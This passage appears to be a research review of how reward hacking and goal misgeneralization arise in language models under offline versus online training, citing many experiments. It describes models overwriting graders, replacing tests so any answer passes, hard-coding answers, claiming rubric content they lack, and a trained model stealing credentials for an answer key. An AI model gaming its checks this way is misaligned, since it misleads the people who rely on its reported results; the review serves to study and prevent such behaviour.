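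Such transmission requires the two models to share a starting point or behave very similarly. Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step of imitating the teacher on any data almost always moves the student in the direction of the teacher's own training step, and never moves it away. But GPT-4o-mini's solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o, so the researchers concluded that a hidden signal could explain only part of their result.

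The hidden signal may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on (LoRA). It also weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Their experiments mostly used number sequences to pass on a fondness for particular animals in small open models. They didn't repeat the test with misaligned reasoning in GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service updates that model.

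### Documents that only describe hacking

Training data can change how often a model games its objective even if the data contain no demonstrations of gaming. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright et al., 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers generated two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it tries to maximize reward and often hacks, and another in which it follows the user's intent and never hacks. The documents discuss these tendencies but include no examples of hacking.

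They further trained several base models on one set or the other, then tested them on tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a glowing review of a flawed phone. The table shows how often the two most capable models hacked.

| Model | Before the documents | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
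| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The pattern didn't hold for every model. Pro-hacking documents caused no increase in the second-largest model of the series, and anti-hacking documents caused no decrease in the smallest. A language model judged the answers, often by vague criteria such as whether the writing was pretentious.

Hu and colleagues also tested a more blatant exploit in which the model could overwrite the function that graded its code. Before this test, they gave the Haiku models a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. The model trained on pro-hacking documents attempted the exploit in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without documents and 0.01% for the model trained on anti-hacking documents. Only the first model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

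Further training with more realistic supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning removed most of the damage. Attempts to overwrite the grader fell to zero or within error of it, but small increases in subtler hacking remained, some of which may have been noise. The benefit of the anti-hacking documents persisted after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour but not after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning overrides the documents more thoroughly because its examples come from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning works with what the model already tends to write.

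In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how descriptions of AI behaviour affect a model when training never scores its own outputs. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with synthetic documents about AI behaviour making up about 1% of the data. On questions offering an aligned and a misaligned action, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned one 45% of the time. Documents about misaligned AI raised this to 51%, and documents about aligned AI lowered it to 9%.

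All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The harm from the negative documents did not last, and the model trained on them ended up better than the ordinary one. These questions measure which action a model picks from a written description, so they are indirect evidence about gaming.

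Training on descriptions of exploits seems mainly to strengthen tendencies that a model already has. EleutherAI's *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) is a version of Qwen3-8B trained first on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking, then on ordinary chat and coding examples. Nearly 3,000 of the documents covered the exploits in the group's own coding problems. When asked to hack, the model succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original. Its exploits were concentrated in the same three types that the original used, although the documents described others. The training also cut its rate of honest solutions from 15.3% to 7.9%.

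A description's effect on a model may depend on earlier reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact Python construction, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code shows how strongly the model follows the grader's preferences.

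They repeated this at several points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. The model got its belief about what earns reward from the documents, and reinforcement learning had made it more inclined to act on that belief.

Training a model on documents about reward hacking can't reliably control what it later learns from hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it later learned to hack.

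### Keeping the search and changing the prompt

If a model can learn gaming from examples without search, training that keeps the search might also be able to teach less gaming. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes such a method. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the usual flawed reward scores them. The update then treats the answers as responses to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The method reduced overfitting to evaluation criteria, special-casing incorrect tests, overwriting the evaluation function and flattering the user.

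One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the fine-tuning update. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each task under a neutral prompt, and a judge picked the best by a crude standard such as length or certain keywords. Fine-tuning on the winning answers under the same neutral prompt increased gaming. When the training prompt instead told the model to overfit to the evaluation criteria, gaming fell below its starting level. Both runs sampled and selected answers in the same way, so the difference came from the training prompt.

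This is the reverse of the experiment with perfect labels, in which training on honest answers written under a bad prompt taught the model to hack under a neutral prompt. In both cases, the model seems to learn how the answers it trains on differ from what the prompt would have led it to write. It learns restraint from answers that stay fairly honest when the prompt invites cheating, and it learns to hack from answers that dwell on the tests after an innocent request.

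The evidence from online reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and a reward model that favoured lies a weak detector had missed. Recontextualization reduced deception, but they later found that much of the benefit came from how they computed GRPO's probability ratio. The ratio often fell outside the clipping range, so many answers didn't contribute to the update. Unrelated prompts with the same side effect did about as well. A test on flattery, which used three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning, doesn't have this problem. Recontextualization matched ordinary training on answer quality in that test and produced less flattery.

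Recontextualization can do worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, it cut deception from 11.2% to 6.0%, while ordinary training cut it to 4.4%. Recontextualization also weakened instruction-following in some tests, probably because it trained the model to give answers that didn't do what the prompt asked.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic used a related method, inoculation prompting, in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also notes that the method only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

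*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds a regularizer to training without changing the task reward. In its coding environment, a flawed grader accepted any test function the model defined, as long as the function ran without an error. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a hacking rate of 49.8% under one prompt. The regularizer suppressed hacking under every prompt tested and kept the gain in accuracy.

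Search alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model games, since the same sampling and the same flawed reward can lead to more gaming or less. But these methods may also work partly by causing the search to find fewer hacks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* points out that a model less inclined to hack produces fewer hacks for reinforcement learning to reward. A prompt that discourages cheating during sampling has the same effect from the first round. The GPT-4.1-mini experiment avoids this complication because it used a single round of selection and a neutral sampling prompt. Its result is therefore the clearest evidence that gaming depends on how a model learns from the selected outputs as well as on how they were found.

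## Could weaker search hide misgeneralization instead of preventing it?

A model that rarely games its objective may still have learned the wrong goal. The sceptical argument is that weaker search makes this harder to detect:

1. The training data fit several goals. Code that passes locked tests, for example, fits both "implement the description" and "get the tests to pass".
2. A weakly optimized model rarely reaches the situations in which those goals call for different actions.
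3. Its good record is therefore little evidence about which goal it learned.
4. More capable use later, with longer tasks, more attempts or further training, does reach those situations, and the model may then pursue the wrong goal.

How much a clean record proves depends on how often the model faces situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. Suppose a developer thinks a coding model is equally likely to have learned either goal, and that a model with the wrong one edits the tests whenever it meets a bug it can't fix and a test file it can edit. If one task in 100 is like that, 1,000 clean tasks lower the probability of the wrong goal from 50% to less than 0.01%. If only one in 10,000 is, they lower it only to 47.5%, and a model with the wrong goal would almost certainly edit tests during a deployment of 100,000 tasks.

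More testing can't always reveal hidden misgeneralization. *Giving AIs safe motivations* defines "dangerous inputs" as contexts in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. The system's motivations have to stay safe in those contexts too, but developers have good reason not to create such contexts just to test this.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The standard example of training data that fit two goals comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the game with PPO. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which lay at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still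 dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

The reward was correct throughout, since an agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But in training, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin, and it appears to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward. An agent that got stuck or fell into a pit would have a capability failure instead.

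*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning. It covers any model that has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal in the new setting but behaves there in a way that fits some other goal. The model need not represent a goal internally. The paper separates this failure from specification gaming, in which some of the feedback is wrong, as when an edited test file earns full marks. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when all the feedback is right, if the feedback doesn't distinguish the intended goal from others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur in the same system.

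The remedies also differ. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure without changing the reward, by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels.

Taking away the agent's search would not have helped. Suppose someone recorded expert players on the original levels and trained an agent to imitate them. Every recording would end at the coin and at the right-hand wall, so the imitator would face the same ambiguity. Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model with no reinforcement learning. They gave DeepMind's Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model often requested a value anyway, with questions such as "What's 6?"

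More search over actions would not have helped in CoinRun either, because the coin was always at the end of the training levels, whatever the agent did. The agent needed to train on levels with the coin in other places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains the agent on situations where it falls furthest short of the best achievable score. The results were promising, but current versions of the method don't always prevent goal misgeneralization.

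### How weakness can conceal a goal

In CoinRun, the developers' choice of levels hid the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues built another example, in which the agent's incompetence hid a wrong goal. An agent in a small grid world earned reward by chopping trees, which regrew faster when more were standing. At first it chopped so few trees that the grid was usually full, and chopping faster always earned more reward. Its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

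This supports the claim that a weak agent can have a good record because it hasn't reached the situations that matter. But the agent was learning online, and continued training taught it to spare the trees when few were left. An agent frozen at its early peak would have had the good record without that later correction. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree before it learned to spare them.

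Greater capability can also make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of its environment and a learned reward. A better environment model normally helps the policy generalize, but if the learned reward is biased, it helps the policy plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Ambiguous training in language models

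Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) made a language-model version of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models on them with GRPO. Every reward was accurate, but the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

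On test questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, while a copy trained on shuffled options got about 67% right. The models could still solve some of the problems. For the 3-billion-parameter version, a judge model classified 66% of responses as reasoning to the correct solution and then selecting a wrong option, though a stricter check of the numbers in the reasoning put the figure at 19%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the ambiguity in training made misgeneralization possible but not inevitable.

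The smaller model also favored A outside mathematics, choosing it 72–80% of the time on 50 questions about other subjects, compared with 24–32% for the copies trained on shuffled options. After 200 more training steps with shuffled mathematics options, two of its runs still chose A about 84% of the time on those questions.

Sampling their own answers throughout training didn't protect these models. Offline training doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that models imitating the same examples can learn opposite goals, depending on their earlier training. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on documents about trading-ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same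 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. On new cases where the two conflicted, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the other chose profit 92% of the time.

As in CoinRun, a few distinguishing examples had a large effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first copy followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In ordinary chat, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

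They also compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on a Gemma 4 model, both on ambiguous tasks. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control model after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after GRPO without written reasoning. Search therefore affected which goal the model ended up with, and here it weakened the one the researchers had tried to instil. Supervised fine-tuning preserved more of the earlier training, which is an advantage only if that training instilled the right goal.

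### The warning that an offline run may not give

Removing search may also deprive developers of information. If a model starts gaming its objective during online training, developers can see that the objective is flawed and fix it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run whose developers audited the training environments before launch. The model's attempts during training exposed many more problems, and the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. One coding environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history.

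An offline run on stored solutions might never have exposed either flaw. The developers could then have deployed the model, or reused the environments for a later online run, without knowing about them. Some of the 305 fixes repaired broken tasks, such as problems with empty descriptions, rather than exploits.

The warning also covers only flaws that affect the score. PPO's rewards in CoinRun did not reveal the flaw, because running right earned full reward. Even a model that learned to game through extensive search can be hard to recognize afterwards. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to obtain an answer key. But it appeared aligned in evaluations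 without a clear grader or a chance to earn reward by misbehaving.

Offline training can remove a warning more directly, by targeting the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail or sabotage. Supervised fine-tuning on similar dilemmas, with responses that explained the model's ethical reasoning, cut misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 3%. But it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, so it made the problem harder to detect while leaving much of it in place.

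In another offline dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This dataset has 3 million tokens, about 1/28 the size of the largest set of direct examples, but training on it produced the same improvement on the original evaluation and better results on the wider audit. Whether offline training hid the failure or reduced it therefore depended on what the examples taught.

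Developers can also look for warnings outside the main training run. EleutherAI proposed adding easily hackable problems, called "canaries", to an evaluation set to see when hacking emerges. Developers could also train a copy of the model online, study the exploits it finds and then discard it. They would learn about the flaws without reinforcing them in the model they deploy.

### What training never samples, it doesn't reinforce

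The main reply to the hiding argument draws on Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Turner argues that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, rather than being a goal the agent adopts. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at handling rubbish. It has no particular reason to seize the button that dispenses the reward, because training has never reinforced decisions aimed at the button. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximizing policy assume far more exploration than real agents carry out.

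If none of the coding model's training outputs edited a test file, no update directly strengthened test editing. If the model doesn't have that habit, weak search has prevented it rather than hidden it, even if the tests still have a flaw that another model could find.

Hacker-Opus provides some support. Qi and colleagues' starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack in their simulations, but the model trained on hackable environments did. Højmark and colleagues found a related change in a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit coding tests. The original model scored 33 percentage points on their measure of how strongly a model follows its grader's preferences, and the retrained one scored 86. Reinforcing hacking less would presumably have made the model less sensitive to the grader.

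The same results weaken the reply, because Hacker-Opus went on to do worse things than the cheating that training had rewarded. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a more controlled example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on only the questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers.

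The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training never sampled a refusal of a B question, but the model learned to refuse all of them because training strengthened the Alice policy, which refuses B questions. The researchers built this link deliberately, and ordinary behaviours may be less tightly connected. However, training on honest solutions increased hacking in GPT-4o-mini, where nobody had designed such a link.

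The reply is therefore most convincing for an exploit that depends on an arbitrary quirk, such as a string that one grader happens to accept. A model is unlikely to use that string if it never appeared in the model's data or its own samples. The reply is weaker for an exploit that follows from a broader tendency, such as getting tests to pass by any available means. The model may already have that tendency from pretraining, and training on other examples can reinforce it. Turner notes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways the essay doesn't analyse.

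In the essay, Turner also accepts the ambiguity that the sceptics rely on. Turner writes that if the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. If Turner's argument is right, an agent is less likely to seek reward for its own sake, but it may still learn a goal other than the intended one.

### What each side predicts

Weaker search could prevent misgeneralization or only hide it, and these possibilities differ in how the model behaves on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a developer trains the same starting model offline and online, and the offline version edits fewer test files on familiar tasks. The developer can investigate why by comparing both versions with the reference policy.

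| Change in conditions | If offline training prevented the habit | If it only hid the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar prompts, such as an impossible bug with an editable test file | Edits stay at or below the reference policy's rate | Edits become much more common than under the reference policy |
| Best-of-n with a larger n | Edits rise no faster than they do when sampling from the reference policy | Edits rise faster |
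| Renewed reinforcement learning on the flawed tests | Edits take at least as long to spread as they do from the reference policy | Edits spread sooner |

A rise in gaming at larger n does not by itself support the sceptics. If the reference policy edits the tests in one attempt out of 1,000 on an impossible task, best-of-1,000 already returns an edit 63% of the time. If offline training has cut the rate per attempt to one in 100,000, that figure falls to 1%. If it is 1% on familiar tasks but back at 63% on unfamiliar ones, training has reduced gaming only on tasks like those in the training data.

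Testing more prompts can reveal rare tendencies too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt elicits a bad output, even if no sampled output is bad. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities, $p_{\max}$, grows with the number of prompts $N$:

$$-\log p_{\max}(N)\approx C\,N^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ come from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts elicits an edit once in a million attempts and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. The formula predicts about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast misuse at 90,000, it came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. If offline training only hid the habit, the predicted risk should rise more steeply with the number of prompts for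 the offline model than for the reference policy. The forecast assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, so it can't replace a test on unfamiliar tasks.

Even with fixed weights, a model can search during a long session by trying things and remembering the results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a hidden way to find the answer. Models that hacked often needed several games to discover it, then almost always used it again. Two other models never hacked in this setting, but a single clean game would not have distinguished them from the models that did.

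For renewed reinforcement learning, the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues gives a way to estimate how common a hidden tendency was. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only their shares. If policy $i$ has share $w_i$ and average reward $r_i$, and the whole mixture averages $\bar R$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=w_i(r_i-\bar R)-w_j(r_j-\bar R)$$

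Suppose a model has only a hacking policy and an honest policy, and only hacking passes the tests. If the hacking policy starts with a share of one in 1,000, it reaches 50% about 100 times sooner than if it starts at one in 100,000. Under the GRPO equation from Rad and colleagues, it reaches 50% about 10 times sooner. If the offline model starts gaming much sooner than the reference policy under the same training, its tendency to game was probably more common than its record suggested.

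The choice of tasks for this test matters. If honest work and hacking earn the same reward, the equation favours whichever has the larger share at the start, so renewed training on solvable tasks could make a minority hacking policy even rarer. A run without hacking is also weak evidence about tasks it didn't include. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose policies depended on the year attached to each task. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on 2027 tasks.

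## Does gaming appear when search is added after offline training?

If offline training only hides a model's tendency to game its objective, reinforcement learning afterwards should reveal it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models in this order on a task simple enough to measure both the proxy and the true objective exactly. Two models that hardly ever cheated after fine-tuning on stored examples cheated almost every time after reinforcement learning.

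### A number puzzle with editable tests

In the game Countdown, players combine a set of numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. In this version, the model must use each number exactly once. It receives two Python files, one with the puzzle and a space for the answer, and the other with a test that checks it. The model can edit either file and returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, and training never uses it. An attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as a hack.

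Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, although hacking would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then added an offline fine-tuning stage before GRPO. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. Because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, about 1.2% of the kept solutions, or just under 190, were hacks. Models fine-tuned on this dataset still hacked at rates close to zero. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked at rates above 96%, though neither had learned to hack under direct reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

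Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had been trained on too few hacks by building datasets of exactly 2,000 examples and replacing honest solutions with hacks. The table shows the approximate hacking rate each model reached during GRPO.

| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

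Hacking also began latest in all three models when 5% of the examples were hacks. Since the datasets were the same size, a higher proportion of hacks also meant more hacks, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. A comparison with the main experiment suggests that the proportion matters. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 15,599 examples that included almost 190 hacks, its hacking rate stayed below 20%, but with 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, the rate reached about 80%. The two runs also differed in the total amount of fine-tuning.

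Qwen2.5-3B had reached a hacking rate of about 60% under direct reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning it first on data with 5% hacks seems to have made it hack less later. This may be because the other 95% of the data taught it to solve the puzzle.

### Support for both sides

Sceptics of offline training can point to Qwen2.5-7B, which after fine-tuning looked honest on the same task it later gamed during reinforcement learning. But the exploit doesn't seem to have originated in reinforcement learning. The model almost always replaced the test with one that accepts any answer, a trick that o4-mini had used in its solutions. Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained without demonstrations, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

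The models also gamed tasks other than the puzzle. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, a judge model looked for solutions that hard-coded answers to the visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed those tests, the hard-coded share rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO. The exploit in their training data was replacing the test, not hard-coding answers, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that exploit.

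In a control run, however, Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and repeated the same GRPO training. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The original model had therefore learned the exploit from the hacks in its data, and GRPO had made it common. Offline training had not hidden a tendency to hack that any later search would bring out. Without GRPO, the exploit would presumably have stayed rare.

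A hack rate "close to zero" may also have been high enough to serve as a warning. If a fine-tuned model hacks as often as its training data, 1,000 attempts will contain about 12 hacks, which would barely change an average score but would show up in an exact count. A GRPO step with 32 puzzles and eight attempts at each would contain about three hacks, so the search could have reinforced them from the start.

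### A model that already hacks

In some experiments, the starting model hacks so often that the behavior is already visible. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with a flawed automatic check. The model is given six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two others. The correct answer has 12 digits, but the check covers only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint with an error in its first ten digits but the correct last two, so copying the hint passes the check.

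The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and wrong answers that fail the check. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 answers per round and no KL penalty. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Passes but is wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

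Hacking increased in all five runs, which shows how quickly search can amplify a known tendency to hack, in this case with only 320 sampled answers. The experiment doesn't test whether a model that had shown no hacking could have a hidden tendency to hack, because the starting model already hacked in 39.1% of its answers, as the researchers had taught it to.

Hacks became much more common relative to correct answers during training, even though both earned 1 point. They began at about 56% of accepted answers, or 1.3 times as common as correct answers, and ended 44 times as common.

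Moya and colleagues explain how this can happen. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass, $q$ the share of those that are hacks, and $z$ the logarithm of the odds of a hack against a correct answer. With exact gradient steps on a pass-or-fail reward, $z$ changes at the rate

$$\dot z=p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2\right]$$

Here $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in the model's weights that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. The term with $q$ is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows as hacks become more common, so an increase in hacking can cause further increases. The other term can have either sign, and is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. When hacks are rare, $q$ is close to zero,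 so the sign of this other term determines whether their share grows.

In small simulated policies that chose among fixed answers, the effect of training depended heavily on what share of the passing answers were hacks at the start. All the policies began with two-thirds of answers passing the check. When 10% of the passing answers were hacks, training raised both the reward and the share of correct answers. At 30%, the share of correct answers rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. These thresholds depend on how the researchers built the simulation, so they don't carry over to language models.

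They also prove that no one can detect this kind of hacking from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and pass-or-fail labels would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Anyone who adds search to an offline-trained model to see whether it games the reward therefore needs an independent check of the true objective. Such a check can also help guide the search. In a variant of the GRPO run, the researchers labelled a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and used the labels to push the model away from hacks. By the end of the run, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

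### More caution offline, more hacking online?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that careful offline training can itself increase later gaming. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β holds the model closer to the reference policy, and then trained each version online on grade-school mathematics. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct final answers.

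They measured hacking by comparing how far each reward had moved from its starting value:

$$G(t)=\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\text{proxy}}(0)|}-\frac{r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|r_{\text{true}}(0)|},\qquad \text{damage}=\int_0^T\max(G(t),0)\,dt$$

The damage was 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1.00 and 145.8 for β = 2.38. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that more conservative offline training leads to more hacking online.

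The evidence for this is weak. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues used each run's DPO β to scale the online stage's penalty for moving away from the DPO model, so the online stage differed between runs too, with the highest β 7.7 times the lowest. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal KL, a penalty can widen the gap between proxy and true scores, so the online penalty could explain the result without any effect from DPO.

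The damage measure is another reason for doubt. $G$ was negative for most of the training, meaning the true reward had done better than the proxy relative to its starting value, and the measure ignores those periods. With the lowest β, $G$ swung to about −3 million, which suggests that the calculation divided by a starting reward close to zero.

The measurements also don't fit the proposed explanation. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's outputs less varied, which concentrates them where the reward models are unreliable. But the three DPO models had nearly identical entropy (a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are), at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's proof also concludes that entropy rises with β, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. The reward models disagreed slightly more about the most conservative model's answers,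 although those answers were closer to the reward models' training data.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a much clearer difference between two starting points for reinforcement learning. A language model gave the reward by judging answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Before this training, students learned from a larger teacher that could see the rubric. One student imitated the teacher's stored answers. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a method called on-policy distillation.

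After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, 75.2% of the first student's answers contained statements such as claims to have met the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the second student's. One answer received full marks for claiming to contain a derivation that it did not give. The researchers then regraded the flagged answers, telling the judge to give no credit for such claims. The first student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's only from 0.894 to 0.889.

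Wang and colleagues suggest that the first student learned these claims from the stored answers, because they had told the teacher to maximize its rubric score. However, in a separate run without that instruction, reinforcement learning still led to a different exploit: the model wrote outlines that earned credit for content they left out. In tests on health questions, imitating stored answers made the student's outputs less varied than on-policy distillation did. This may have left fewer good answers for the later search to reinforce and so made exploits easier to find.

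### Taught, easier to find, or found anyway

Gaming that appears after renewed search can have three explanations:

- **The offline data taught the exploit.** The model already produces it more often than the starting model did, and search makes it common.
- **Offline training made the exploit easier to find.** It might make honest solutions rarer, for example, so that an occasional exploit stands out more in its group.
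- **The search would have found the exploit anyway.** The starting model develops it under the same reinforcement learning, without the offline stage.

Countdown-Code has clear cases of two of these. Qwen2.5-7B hacked only after fine-tuning on data that contained hacks, which suggests the data caused the hacking. Qwen2.5-3B hacked without any fine-tuning by the researchers, so an offline stage isn't needed to explain its exploit.

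In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) controlled the teaching more closely. They used language models to judge answers to mathematics problems, some of which accept absurd answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with 14 kinds of absurd answer. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data, and the researchers rotated these shares so that a kind's share changed from one starting model to another. A judge's tendency to accept an answer therefore stayed fixed while the model's tendency to produce it changed.

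An answer's exposure is the product of the model's tendency to produce it and the judge's tendency to accept it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the answer with the highest exposure took off first. The answer that the judge accepted most readily took off first in only six of them. A flaw in the reward therefore isn't enough to predict gaming. The model also has to produce outputs that exploit the flaw, and offline training can change how often it does.

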